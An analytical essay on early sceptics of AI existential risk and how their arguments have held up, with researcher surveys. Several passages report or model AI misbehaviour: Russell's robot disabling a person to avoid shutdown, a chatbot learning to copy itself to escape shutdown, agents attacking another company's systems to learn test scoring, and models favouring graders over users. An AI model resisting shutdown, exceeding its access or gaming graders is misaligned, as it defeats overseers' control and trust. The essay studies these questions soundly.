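Some sceptics dismissed warnings about superintelligence because they thought machines as capable as people were too far off to worry about. Others thought such machines would not be dangerous. The doubts about timing were reasonable on the evidence of 2013, but they were a poor reason to put off all preparation, and progress since then has undone most of them. Those who doubted the danger were right that intelligence alone does not give a machine goals, but they paid too little attention to the goals that people would give machines or train into them.

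A person can hold either doubt without the other. Gary Marcus thought in 2013 that human-level AI was decades away and still wanted people to start work on safety. The best-known sceptics also differed from one another on both points:

| Sceptic | Position at the time | Statements | Will machines match people? | Would they be dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Allen | Co-founder of Microsoft | 2011 | Not by 2045 | Not part of his argument |
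| Yann LeCun | Head of Facebook's AI laboratory | 2014–2015 | Yes, at an unknown date | Not unless people build in destructive drives |
| Rodney Brooks | Roboticist and company founder | 2014–2015 | Most likely not for centuries | Only with intent and an understanding of people, which no machine had |
| Oren Etzioni | Head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle | 2014 | Not for many years | No, because intelligence does not bring goals of its own |
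| Andrew Ng | Chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu | 2015 | Perhaps in hundreds of years | Perhaps, by then |

Most of these statements were made after 2013, once Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and later Bill Gates had spoken about the danger and reporters wanted a reply from the field, so they are weaker evidence of what the same people thought in 2013. The published objections from before 2014 are mostly about timing. They include Allen's article, the AAAI panel's report and *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He thought superintelligent AI within a century was possible but less likely than people commonly supposed. Objections to the danger itself are harder to find. Pat Hayes called the idea of extinction ludicrous in his email to Alexander Kruel but gave no argument. Marcus came closest to the later arguments in October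 2013, when he remarked that Deep Blue had never shown any interest in acquiring resources.

### "It is too far off to work on"

Allen made his case in October 2011, in a *Technology Review* article written with his colleague Mark Greaves. He was answering Kurzweil, who had set the date of the singularity at 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly like this:

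1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. People could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. None of these is likely by 2045, because brain science and AI advance irregularly, and each discovery uncovers more complexity.
4. Human-level AI is therefore unlikely by 2045.

The point about software was a good reply to Kurzweil, whose date came largely from trends in hardware. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had made the same point a year earlier. Allen's claim about slow progress was weaker. AI Impacts objects that he described progress without measuring it, so nobody could tell whether it was too slow to reach a given point by a given date. Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and had apparently not read the book whose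 title he was parodying.

LeCun's doubts were about forecasting in general. In February 2014, Piatetsky asked him in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* whether AI would reach Kurzweil's singularity. LeCun answered that intelligent machines were clearly a matter of time. But he compared research to driving in thick fog on what seems to be an open highway but is really a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. Several earlier methods had each produced optimism and then a backlash, and he thought deep learning might do the same.

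He also distrusted the growth curve behind the singularity. Exponential growth never becomes infinite by any finite date, so a literal singularity requires faster growth, and he thought futurists ignored the friction that slows real processes. With friction, growth may follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and later flattens. Suppose an ability starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 1,000. When exponential growth would have taken it to 10, growth along the S-curve would have taken it to 9.9, a difference an observer could hardly detect. When exponential growth would have taken it to 1,000, growth along the S-curve would have taken it to only 500. This is a good reason to distrust extrapolation, but it doesn't show where the ceiling is. The warning is about machines well above human ability, which a finite but high ceiling would still allow.

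In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), Brooks used the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by his former company, to show how far AI still had to go. A Roomba comes out on schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture and circles over a dirty patch until it no longer detects dirt. Brooks thought it perhaps had more intention than any other robot. Yet it treats a person like any other obstacle and doesn't know that houses exist. Deep learning could pick out videos with cats in them, but it gave a machine little idea of what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders.

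Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, argued that confusing performance with competence misleads people about both the promise and the danger of AI. When a person labels a photograph correctly, we can safely assume that they also know a good deal about what is in it, but in 2015 nobody could assume that about a machine. The distinction matters for Omohundro's chess robot, which cannot protect its plug unless it understands plugs and owners.

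Brooks described the machines accurately, but his forecast was no better founded than the ones he attacked. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found no difference between experts' predictions and other people's. Many put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". Yet in the same essay he wrote that an AI capable of successful malevolence would most likely take centuries. If experts cannot predict the date, they cannot know that it is centuries away rather than decades.

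Ng took the doubt about timing as a reason not to work on the problem yet. He had served on the AAAI panel and founded Google's deep-learning project before he moved to Baidu. In early 2015 he told a reporter, for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but working on either now wasn't productive. The Future of Life Institute reported that he repeated the comparison that December at a symposium on the effects of machine learning, using Alpha Centauri instead of Mars.

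Ng had a technical reason for expecting human-level AI to take a long time. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had processed far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they were still much worse than human translators. He inferred that people learn by a very different method, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Today's language models still learn from vastly more text than any person reads, but this inefficiency turned out not to be much of an obstacle, because companies could supply the text and the computing power.

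Ng was also less certain than his comparison suggests. In an interview reposted by Ciencia en Canoa (2015), he said he didn't know what would happen in five years, so he had no basis for ruling out superintelligence within thirty.

Preparation may need to begin early even if the expected wait is long. If it takes 20 years, it needs to start 20 years before the earliest date with a serious chance of being right, which may be much earlier than the most likely date. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave human-level machines a 10 per cent chance by 2024 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. On those figures, a 20-year programme that began in 2013 would finish well before 2050 but would still have more than a 10 per cent chance of being too late. The Mars comparison also leaves out a difference in effort. Nobody in 2015 was moving large numbers of people to Mars, but DeepMind was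 trying to build AGI with Google's money. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of its sale to Google.

As of December 2026, the argument from distance has failed for intellectual work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, with the company's AI, Claude. The leading models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Engineers took the third of Allen's routes, building from scratch, but in a way his argument did not allow for. They trained very large networks and let the training find the program, so nobody had to understand the brain first, or even the finished network. Brooks's scepticism has held up better for physical work, where robots still cannot do most of what a nurse or a cook does.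 No AI has yet matched people at everything, so Allen's conclusion about 2045 is still open.

### "Intelligence is not autonomy"

Etzioni's argument is about danger, and it would apply even if human-level AI were due next year. He published it in December 2014 in reply to Musk and Hawking. As quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". Expecting an AI to act for its own purposes was, he thought, like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. His reasoning has three steps:

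1. The warning assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine will form goals of its own.
2. Intelligence and autonomy are separate, even though people have both.
3. Making machines more intelligent will therefore not make them pursue their own goals.

In a 2017 lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, Etzioni illustrated the distinction between intelligence and autonomy with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. He called it a savant and "a fancy calculator" that did not even know it had won. LeCun drew the same distinction, according to Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015).

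The separation is real, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis had already made it part of the warning. Etzioni mistakenly thought the warning assumes that machines form their own goals. The chess robot pursues the goal its maker gave it, and the harm comes from how it does so. When Etzioni criticised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a later article, MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that he was not even addressing the reason for the book's impact.

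The word "autonomy" added to the confusion because it has two meanings. It can mean choosing one's own purposes, which is what Etzioni had in mind when he wrote that people wrongly expect free will to come with intelligence. It can also mean pursuing someone else's purpose without asking permission at each step. A calculator has neither kind of autonomy, but a programmer can give a system the second kind by adding a short loop, as Tallinn had told Karnofsky in 2011. The warning requires only the second kind.

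Other sceptics treated the warning as a prediction that machines would become conscious. Ng told Splinter that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a writer who had managed AI researchers asked readers whether they would want a self-driving car that had opinions, asked for a raise or refused to enter certain neighbourhoods. They would not, the writer argued, so companies had little reason to build one. But a machine can pursue a goal persistently without feeling anything, and customers do want a car that reaches its destination without further instructions.

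Companies now sell AI agents that act for hours with little supervision. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents being tested had coordinated without permission and attacked another company's systems. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored, and had not adopted a new overall goal. Etzioni was right that intelligence and autonomy are different things, but wrong to find this reassuring, because people had strong commercial reasons to combine them.

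### "Machines will not want to survive unless people build that in"

LeCun's argument draws on biology. In Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, he said that AIs would probably have emotions of a sort, since he took emotions to be the effects of basic drives and the anticipation of rewards. But he saw no reason for machines to have a self-preservation instinct, and thought they would be greedy or domineering only if people made them so. He returned to the subject in 2019 with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Put together, the argument is this:

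1. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate, because evolution gave them those drives.
2. Machines do not evolve, so they have only the drives that people build into them.
3. People have no reason to build in a drive to survive or dominate.
4. Machines will therefore not have one.

Omohundro and Bostrom had already given the main reply, which is that survival is useful for almost any goal, so nobody has to build in a drive to survive separately. Stuart Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it has been switched off. Parlons Futur reproduces part of his dispute with LeCun. LeCun said that he fully understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to design a superintelligent machine but stupid enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

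The two men and several colleagues debated the point publicly in 2019, and a toy example of Russell's shows where they disagreed. A robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it does not. A person may switch it off on the way, with probability *p*, so its expected score is 1 − *p*. If the robot also has a button that disables the person, pressing it raises the expected score to 1. Pressing the button is therefore the best plan, however small *p* is, even though nobody programmed the robot to fear death.

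Zador answered that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button has a chance *c* of ending in failure, the expected score is 1 − *c*, and the robot should press it only when *c* is smaller than *p*. LeCun answered that any sane designer would add a safeguard to the score. With a penalty of 100 points for harming a person, pressing the button becomes by far the worst choice.

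Both replies work in the toy example. Outside it, a penalty covers only the harms that somebody thought to penalise, and a robot that loses points for hurting people might lock the kitchen door instead. LeCun accepted that designers would miss things, but expected them to correct the objective as problems appeared, just as lawmakers amend laws. His argument had shifted from a claim about machines, that a drive to survive could not arise unless people built it in, to a prediction about engineers and companies, that competent engineers would stop such a drive from doing harm.

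He also argued from biology. If having any goal at all really led to goals such as gaining power, he asked, why do orangutans, which are intelligent but solitary, not try to dominate others? The example shows that an intelligent creature need not crave power, but it does not show that machines trained to maximise a score will resemble orangutans more than people. It is also not evidence against the claim about survival, since orangutans protect their own lives.

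Evidence that today's chatbots want to survive is weaker than some headlines suggest. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines a test that led Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to say that chatbots "want to survive like we do". The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. It then learned from an email they supplied that the company was shutting it down for having that aim, and how it could copy itself to another server. Hinton defended his remark with Russell's argument that an intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will see that it needs to survive. But with a prompt like that, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot wanted to survive or was following instructions.

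*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) provides better evidence against the premise that machines have only the drives people build in. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. Nobody deliberately built this preference into the model. It grew because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high score.

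Part of LeCun's claim still stands, because a wish to please a grader is not a wish to survive or dominate. He has not changed his mind about the outcome. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that machines will without question become as intelligent as people in every domain, and that "we will still be their boss" even when they are better at research. His reason is that people will use these tools to help themselves and will keep directing them. This describes what people want from the machines, but the dispute has always been about whether people will get it.

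### "Nobody can study safety before the system exists"

Some sceptics argued that safety research had to wait for a design, because the right precautions depend on how the machine works. If nobody in 2013 knew how an AGI would work, research on its safety probably assumed the wrong design. This objection is easy to confuse with the argument that human-level AI was far off, but someone who expected human-level AI within twenty years could still hold it.

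Ng came closest to saying this when he asked how anyone could "productively worry" about Mars before people had set foot on it. Brooks called worry about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time" because he thought such AI was centuries away. He did not argue that safety research was impossible in principle. LeCun made the argument explicitly in the 2019 exchange, saying that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design, the participants might as well be debating the sex of angels. He expected safety to develop as it had for aircraft and cars, whose makers learned from early failures.

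Musk had said that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had taken great steps to ensure safety, so Popular Science asked Vicarious, a start-up he had invested in, what it was doing. Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence. Popular Science took this as a sign that the danger was imaginary. The company's inaction is equally consistent with Barrat's complaint that the people building AI were not preparing, and Vicarious was one of the companies on his list.

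The comparison with aircraft works for accidents that leave people able to investigate and rebuild. After an airliner crash, engineers can study the wreckage and change the next aircraft. The people giving the warning were worried about a failure after which nobody could make corrections, and learning from accidents does not help with that kind of failure. LeCun would reply that failures on that scale do not happen by accident, but that reply depends on his argument about drives, which the comparison does not strengthen.

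Etzioni's own work is a counterexample to the claim that early work is impossible. A LessWrong post, *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, pointed out that in 1994 he had co-written one of the most-read mainstream papers on the long-term safety of AI. In *The First Law of Robotics*, he and Daniel Weld asked how a software agent could recognise harm and avoid causing it while carrying out an order. They worked out partial answers for the planning programs of their day. Those programs are now obsolete, but the question is still relevant.

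Around 2013, the Singularity Institute hoped for something close to a proof that a machine rewriting its own code would stay safe. The companies that now lead the field built networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and nobody can prove anything like that about them. The sceptics were right that these researchers were imagining the wrong designs. Some of today's main safety methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers or examining what happens inside a network, needed machines that barely existed in 2013.

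The early work did better at predicting how machines might fail. Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote in 2010 that an unsafe machine might act benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop doing so. Researchers now test for this in systems that work very differently from the ones Yudkowsky pictured. A reasonable funder in 2013 might have concluded that it was too early to fund detailed engineering but worth paying a few people to describe the problem carefully.

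As of December 2026, this objection no longer applies to research on existing models, which thousands of people can examine. It may still apply to research on whatever replaces them. LeCun, who now leads a company developing a different approach, thinks AI needs several conceptual breakthroughs to reach human level, because language models cannot plan properly or understand the physical world. If he is right, today's safety researchers may also be studying the wrong kind of system, and they will have to find out which of their results apply to the new kind.

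### "Alarm distracts from present harms and could damage the field"

Some sceptics objected more to the warning's effects than to its truth. For the years before 2013, only the objection that superintelligence was far off is better documented. Aaronson wrote in 2008 that the possibility of superintelligence did not remove the need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change. In 2009 the AAAI panel suggested that scientists redirect attention to shorter-term problems.

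In remarks quoted by Marginal Revolution, Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that trading programs might crash the economy and that power grids might overreact to small fluctuations and black out large areas. He thought such worries should be central to the development of new AI systems, but that the idea of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" was not realistic. Ng told Splinter that he worried more about jobs, because intelligent machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers.

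Hardly anyone disputed that present harms matter, but the argument also depends on people having a limited supply of concern, so that alarm about superintelligence leaves less for everything else. The effect on funding in 2013 was tiny. The Singularity Institute spent about $1.3 million in 2012, and little of that would otherwise have gone to making power grids safer. The sceptics had a better case about attention. When Cambridge announced its centre for studying several threats to humanity, four of the seven news reports compared earlier mentioned no danger except AI.

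The two sets of problems also overlap more than Littman's contrast suggests. A trading program that causes a crash is following its makers' instructions, with results they did not intend. This is a smaller version of the central problem in the warning. Automated trading had already helped push the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points within minutes in May 2010. Seth Baum, who took superintelligence seriously, had suggested banning high-frequency trading as a possible first step.

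Littman and Ng were right that ordinary harms would come first. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a photograph of a shoplifter. Someone who had spent 2013 working on such errors would have helped people sooner than someone who spent it on superintelligence. But the first harms to arrive are not necessarily the largest, and their coming first did not justify having nobody work on later ones.

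Etzioni added that fear might lead people to constrain AI and so lose advances that could save lives. This would be a real loss, and supporters of the warning sometimes overlooked it. But he was describing "unjustified fears", so his argument works only for readers who already agree that the fears are unjustified.

The worry about funding came from the field's "winters", periods when governments and companies cut their support after researchers had promised too much. LeCun mentioned them in an interview excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, but he was objecting to the claim that deep learning works just like the brain, not to warnings of disaster. The claim and the warnings are related, since anyone who says AI may soon take over the world is also saying it will soon be extremely powerful. But there is little direct evidence that researchers in 2013 opposed the warnings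 because they feared for their grants.

By 2015 some of them were certainly trying to calm the public. Bart Selman, the AAAI panel's co-chair, signed an open letter that January on making AI beneficial, which newspapers reported as a call to protect humanity from machines. He told Popular Science, for its article *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, that the letter's purpose was to reduce the hysteria. No new AI winter followed, and investors have since put far more money into AI than in all the decades before. Some of the largest sums have gone to Anthropic, whose co-founder Dario Amodei was debating the danger with Karnofsky and Tallinn in 2011.

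## Which AI researchers took the warning seriously, and what divided them from the rest?

A few working AI researchers said publicly before 2014 that machines more intelligent than people could be dangerous. The clearest cases are Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. More spoke up once the subject became prominent. The two sides differed over when human-level AI would arrive and what was worth studying. Some researchers probably kept quiet for fear of looking foolish, but no single explanation fits everyone. Since 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, have become deeply worried, while LeCun still dismisses the danger.

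### On the record before 2014

Legg gave the most detailed early statement in 2011, when he answered Alexander Kruel's emailed questions. He estimated a 10 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. He ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered germ a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

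Legg did not share all of the Singularity Institute's views. He expected the engineers who understood the first human-level machine to make it much more capable before it began to improve itself. After that, progress might be very fast, or it might stall because each gain in intelligence needed far more computing power. He also thought that abstract work on safety would be "very shaky" until people had a concrete idea of how an AGI would work. He wanted much more money for the problem but thought the main obstacle was cultural. He predicted that serious study of the danger would remain on the fringe until researchers expected human-level AI within their own lifetimes. He later told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, because many found such talk "completely bonkers".

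In August 2013 Russell chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a major conference where the AAAI panel had presented its conclusions four years earlier. The speakers included Sebastian Thrun, a member of the AAAI panel, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Bryson, 2013, *IJCAI 2013 Panel*). Nobody from Sandberg's side of the argument had taken part in 2009. The 2010 edition of Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig is better evidence that Russell was worried than the panel's title, because it lists the end of the human race among the possible risks from AI. He had also told Müller and Bostrom, in his comments on their poll, that it was time for the field to grow up.

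Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel, expressed both doubt and concern. In a 2011 interview with the American broadcaster NPR, he said that expecting a virtual receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a jumbo jet. But he also admitted to "mixed feelings" about the singularity, and said the stakes were high enough to justify work even if the chance of such scenarios was small. Alexander (2015) quotes the interview in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post about how the press had covered the field's opinions.

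Most of Russell's best-known statements came later. He wrote on his website that control would become central to AI, just as containment is central to nuclear fusion research. That statement dates from 2014 or later, because it mentions the Future of Life Institute, which started that year. In a November 2014 discussion on the website Edge, he answered people who saw no risk for centuries by recalling that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake is a good reason to distrust confident experts, but physicists needed nine more years and the discovery of fission to make a chain reaction work. By May 2015 Russell was calling for "a fundamental reorientation of the field", in the words of CSER's notice for his Cambridge lecture.

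### Scott Alexander's list

Alexander wrote his post that same month. *Popular Science*, Fusion and Marginal Revolution had all responded to warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates by reporting that people who build AI were not worried. He complained that they relied on "the same couple of cherry-picked AI researchers", chiefly Andrew Ng and LeCun, and did not mention researchers who disagreed.

He replied with a list of his own. To qualify, a researcher had to be a highly cited professor or a respected scientist in industry, and had to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk". Apart from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who were dead, he named ten people:

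| Researcher | Evidence | Called AI dangerous in a dated statement before 2014? |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Omohundro | Paper on AI drives, 2008 | Yes |
| Shane Legg | Thesis, 2008; interview, 2011 | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Textbook, 2010; comment on the poll, 2012–13 | Yes |
| Marcus Hutter | Paper on whether intelligence can explode, 2012 | Partly: he thought the value of an individual life might suddenly drop |
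| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Chapter predicting an intelligence explosion within decades, 2012 | No, though he later called Russell's concerns reasonable |
| David McAllester | Conversation about an "AI chain reaction", 2009 | No, though an undated newspaper article quotes him calling it "incredibly dangerous" |
| Hans Moravec | Book predicting that machines would surpass people by 2050, 1999 | No, he welcomed the prospect |
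| Andrew Davison | Undated web page on the singularity, which he had taken seriously since 2006 | No |
| Richard Sutton | Talk, 2015 | No |
| Murray Shanahan | Book, 2015 | No |

The "and/or" in his criteria lets in Moravec, who expected robots to replace people and regarded them as humanity's heirs. Only three of the ten clearly meet a stricter test of having warned about the danger before 2014.

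Alexander's list refutes the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried, but it doesn't show how common the worry was. He looked for people who supported his case, with suggestions from staff at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, and did not count the equally eminent researchers he left out. The articles he criticised had the same fault, because they drew conclusions about a whole profession from a few interviews. Müller and Bostrom's poll of the most-cited authors is a better guide, despite its missing replies.

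One of Alexander's readers raised another problem. The reader wrote that many astrophysicists believe in life on Mars because optimists about such things are more likely to enter the field, and that the same could be true of AI researchers who believe in superintelligence. Alexander answered that critics who dismissed worried researchers as biased and worried outsiders as ignorant would have ruled out trusting anybody. Another reader replied that both groups might still be unreliable, each for its own reason. That is logically correct, but it would also mean that the confident sceptics in the field deserve no more trust than the worried researchers.

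Alexander argued that the two camps hardly disagreed. In his account, both accepted that human-level AI was nowhere near, that banning AI research would be foolish, and that "a couple of bright people" should start on the early parts of the problem. His best example was LeCun, who had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and far off, people still needed to think about it and design precautions. Horvitz also fitted this account. Within days, Krakovna (2015) of the Future of Life Institute endorsed Alexander's conclusion in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, and wrote that researchers agreed that hype was bad and research into the risks was good.

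Some sceptics did not agree, including Rodney Brooks, who called worry about evil AI an immense waste of time, and Ng, who thought nobody could work on the problem productively yet. Alexander also understated the other side's ambitions, since the Singularity Institute had spoken of a project that might cost millions of dollars a year. He misreported the poll too, writing that 75 per cent of respondents expected superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI, when the median respondent gave it a 75 per cent chance. Still, the headlines had made LeCun and Horvitz seem to disagree with Russell much more than they did.

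### Why they disagreed

Alexander doubted that expected dates divided the two camps, since some of the worried researchers didn't expect human-level AI soon. Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser both expected it considerably later than the poll's respondents did, and the latest date in one large table of predictions came from Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the danger at Oxford. But many of the poll's respondents were AGI enthusiasts. Brooks and Ng, whom reporters were quoting, spoke of centuries, while Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. People who think human-level AI is several centuries away have little reason to study it now, however dangerous they think it would be.

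Bengio's opinion about what deserved research followed largely from how far off he thought human-level AI was. In a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled believing that it was "decades to centuries away". He assumed that AI so distant would probably work quite differently from the systems he knew, so safety mechanisms for it would be hard to design. Legg expected human-level AI fairly soon but still thought most of the abstract work premature.

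Alexander thought the serious disagreement was about speed. Researchers who expected gradual progress could plan to deal with the problem when it arose, but a sudden intelligence explosion would leave no time for that. He conceded that he saw little sign most researchers with opinions on the subject had understood this possibility. If he was right, some of them had missed the argument for starting early rather than rejected it.

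The warning's best-known advocates were also outsiders. Alexander remembered that around 2007 people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed it. Insiders could also feel that the subject was disreputable. Davison, a professor of robot vision, opened his web page on the singularity by saying that he was "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". Russell said that senior people who had never shown concern in public were taking the issue very seriously in private. This suggests that researchers were more worried than their public statements showed, though Russell named nobody and was recruiting allies at the time.

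The complaint about outsiders is still current. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan told Libération that superintelligence is a science-fiction term, and that many of the worried young people at AI companies "aren't really engineers" and come from philosophy or the humanities (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Their training may explain why engineers don't listen to them, but it is weak evidence that they are wrong, and the complaint doesn't apply to Russell, Hinton or Bengio.

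Memories of past hype gave researchers a reason to distrust anyone who said that powerful AI was close. LeCun's complaint that hype had repeatedly killed AI was about inflated promises. A writer for *Slate*, whom Alexander quotes, used it against Musk's warnings. Past hype is a reason to doubt predictions that powerful AI will arrive soon, but it has no bearing on what a superintelligent machine would do if somebody built one.

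Bengio gives the best first-hand account of how careers affected researchers' responses. He wrote that he had built his identity around doing something useful for society, that people in his position tend to brush aside the thought that their work might be "greatly destructive", and that he had looked the other way himself. His account is more specific than Barrat's "normalcy bias" because he says what he stood to lose, but he wrote it after changing his mind and may have reinterpreted his past. Hinton began campaigning in earnest in 2023 after leaving the private sector, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). The timing is consistent with employment having kept him quiet, but equally consistent with his having only just become worried.

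A researcher whose salary comes from a safety grant also has a reason to find the danger serious, and such grants are now much larger than in 2013. The Toronto announcement was of a $700,000 gift for Hinton's safety work. Self-interest doesn't easily explain Legg's position, because he warned about AGI while founding a company to build it.

### Had the sceptics simply not read the arguments?

Barrat had found that most of the AGI builders he met had read little of the literature on the danger. More than ten years later, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tried to measure how much this unfamiliarity mattered. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry, and 9 per cent, or about ten people, were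 safety researchers, mostly from the same Cambridge fellowship programme as Field.

He asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, Bostrom's name for the idea that survival and resources are useful for nearly any goal. He found that 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (His abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all.) Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. These five bear most directly on the dispute:

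| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
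| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have thought both that the risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Alexander had described people who held both views in 2015.

Severin Field's main finding was that the respondents least familiar with safety terms worried least. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 per cent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. He suggested that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

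The relationship is weaker than his conclusion implies. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring it gives 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. The ten safety researchers might account for most of the correlation. It would still be around −0.2 if they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale and familiarity was unrelated to worry among the other hundred people. This assumes that answers were spread about as widely as they were on the other questions.

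Even a strong correlation would not show which side was right. Learning the arguments may persuade people, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the danger and to take jobs studying it. People who know the most astrological terms are probably also the most likely to believe in astrology, but that is not evidence that astrology works. A sceptic could even cite the survey against the worried side, because the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Knowing a term is also different from knowing an argument. Half of the sample expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, although most of them barely knew the name for the idea.

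Field's survey also included an experiment, which is a better test of whether ignorance causes scepticism. He randomly gave respondents one of four short readings: a passage by Russell, Joy's essay, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the readings had any effect. The test was weak, since each reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got beyond this stage, or about 22 for each reading. But much longer exposure had a similar result for Bengio, who read and evaluated Russell's 2019 book on the subject before publication, understood the argument, and still believed that AI research was on a good course.

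### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Bengio changed his mind after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. He looked for its failures and found some, but within two months he was impressed by how rarely it failed. Its successor, GPT-4, reasoned better, apparently without any fundamentally new design. He cut his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, or roughly 2028 to 2043.

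Bengio was also impressed by Hinton's argument about how quickly machines can share knowledge. Speech conveys only about 39 bits of information per second, so people share knowledge slowly, while computers running copies of the same network can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. A machine that was only as good at learning as a person could therefore still end up knowing far more. Bengio concluded that superhuman AI would follow automatically from human-level AI.

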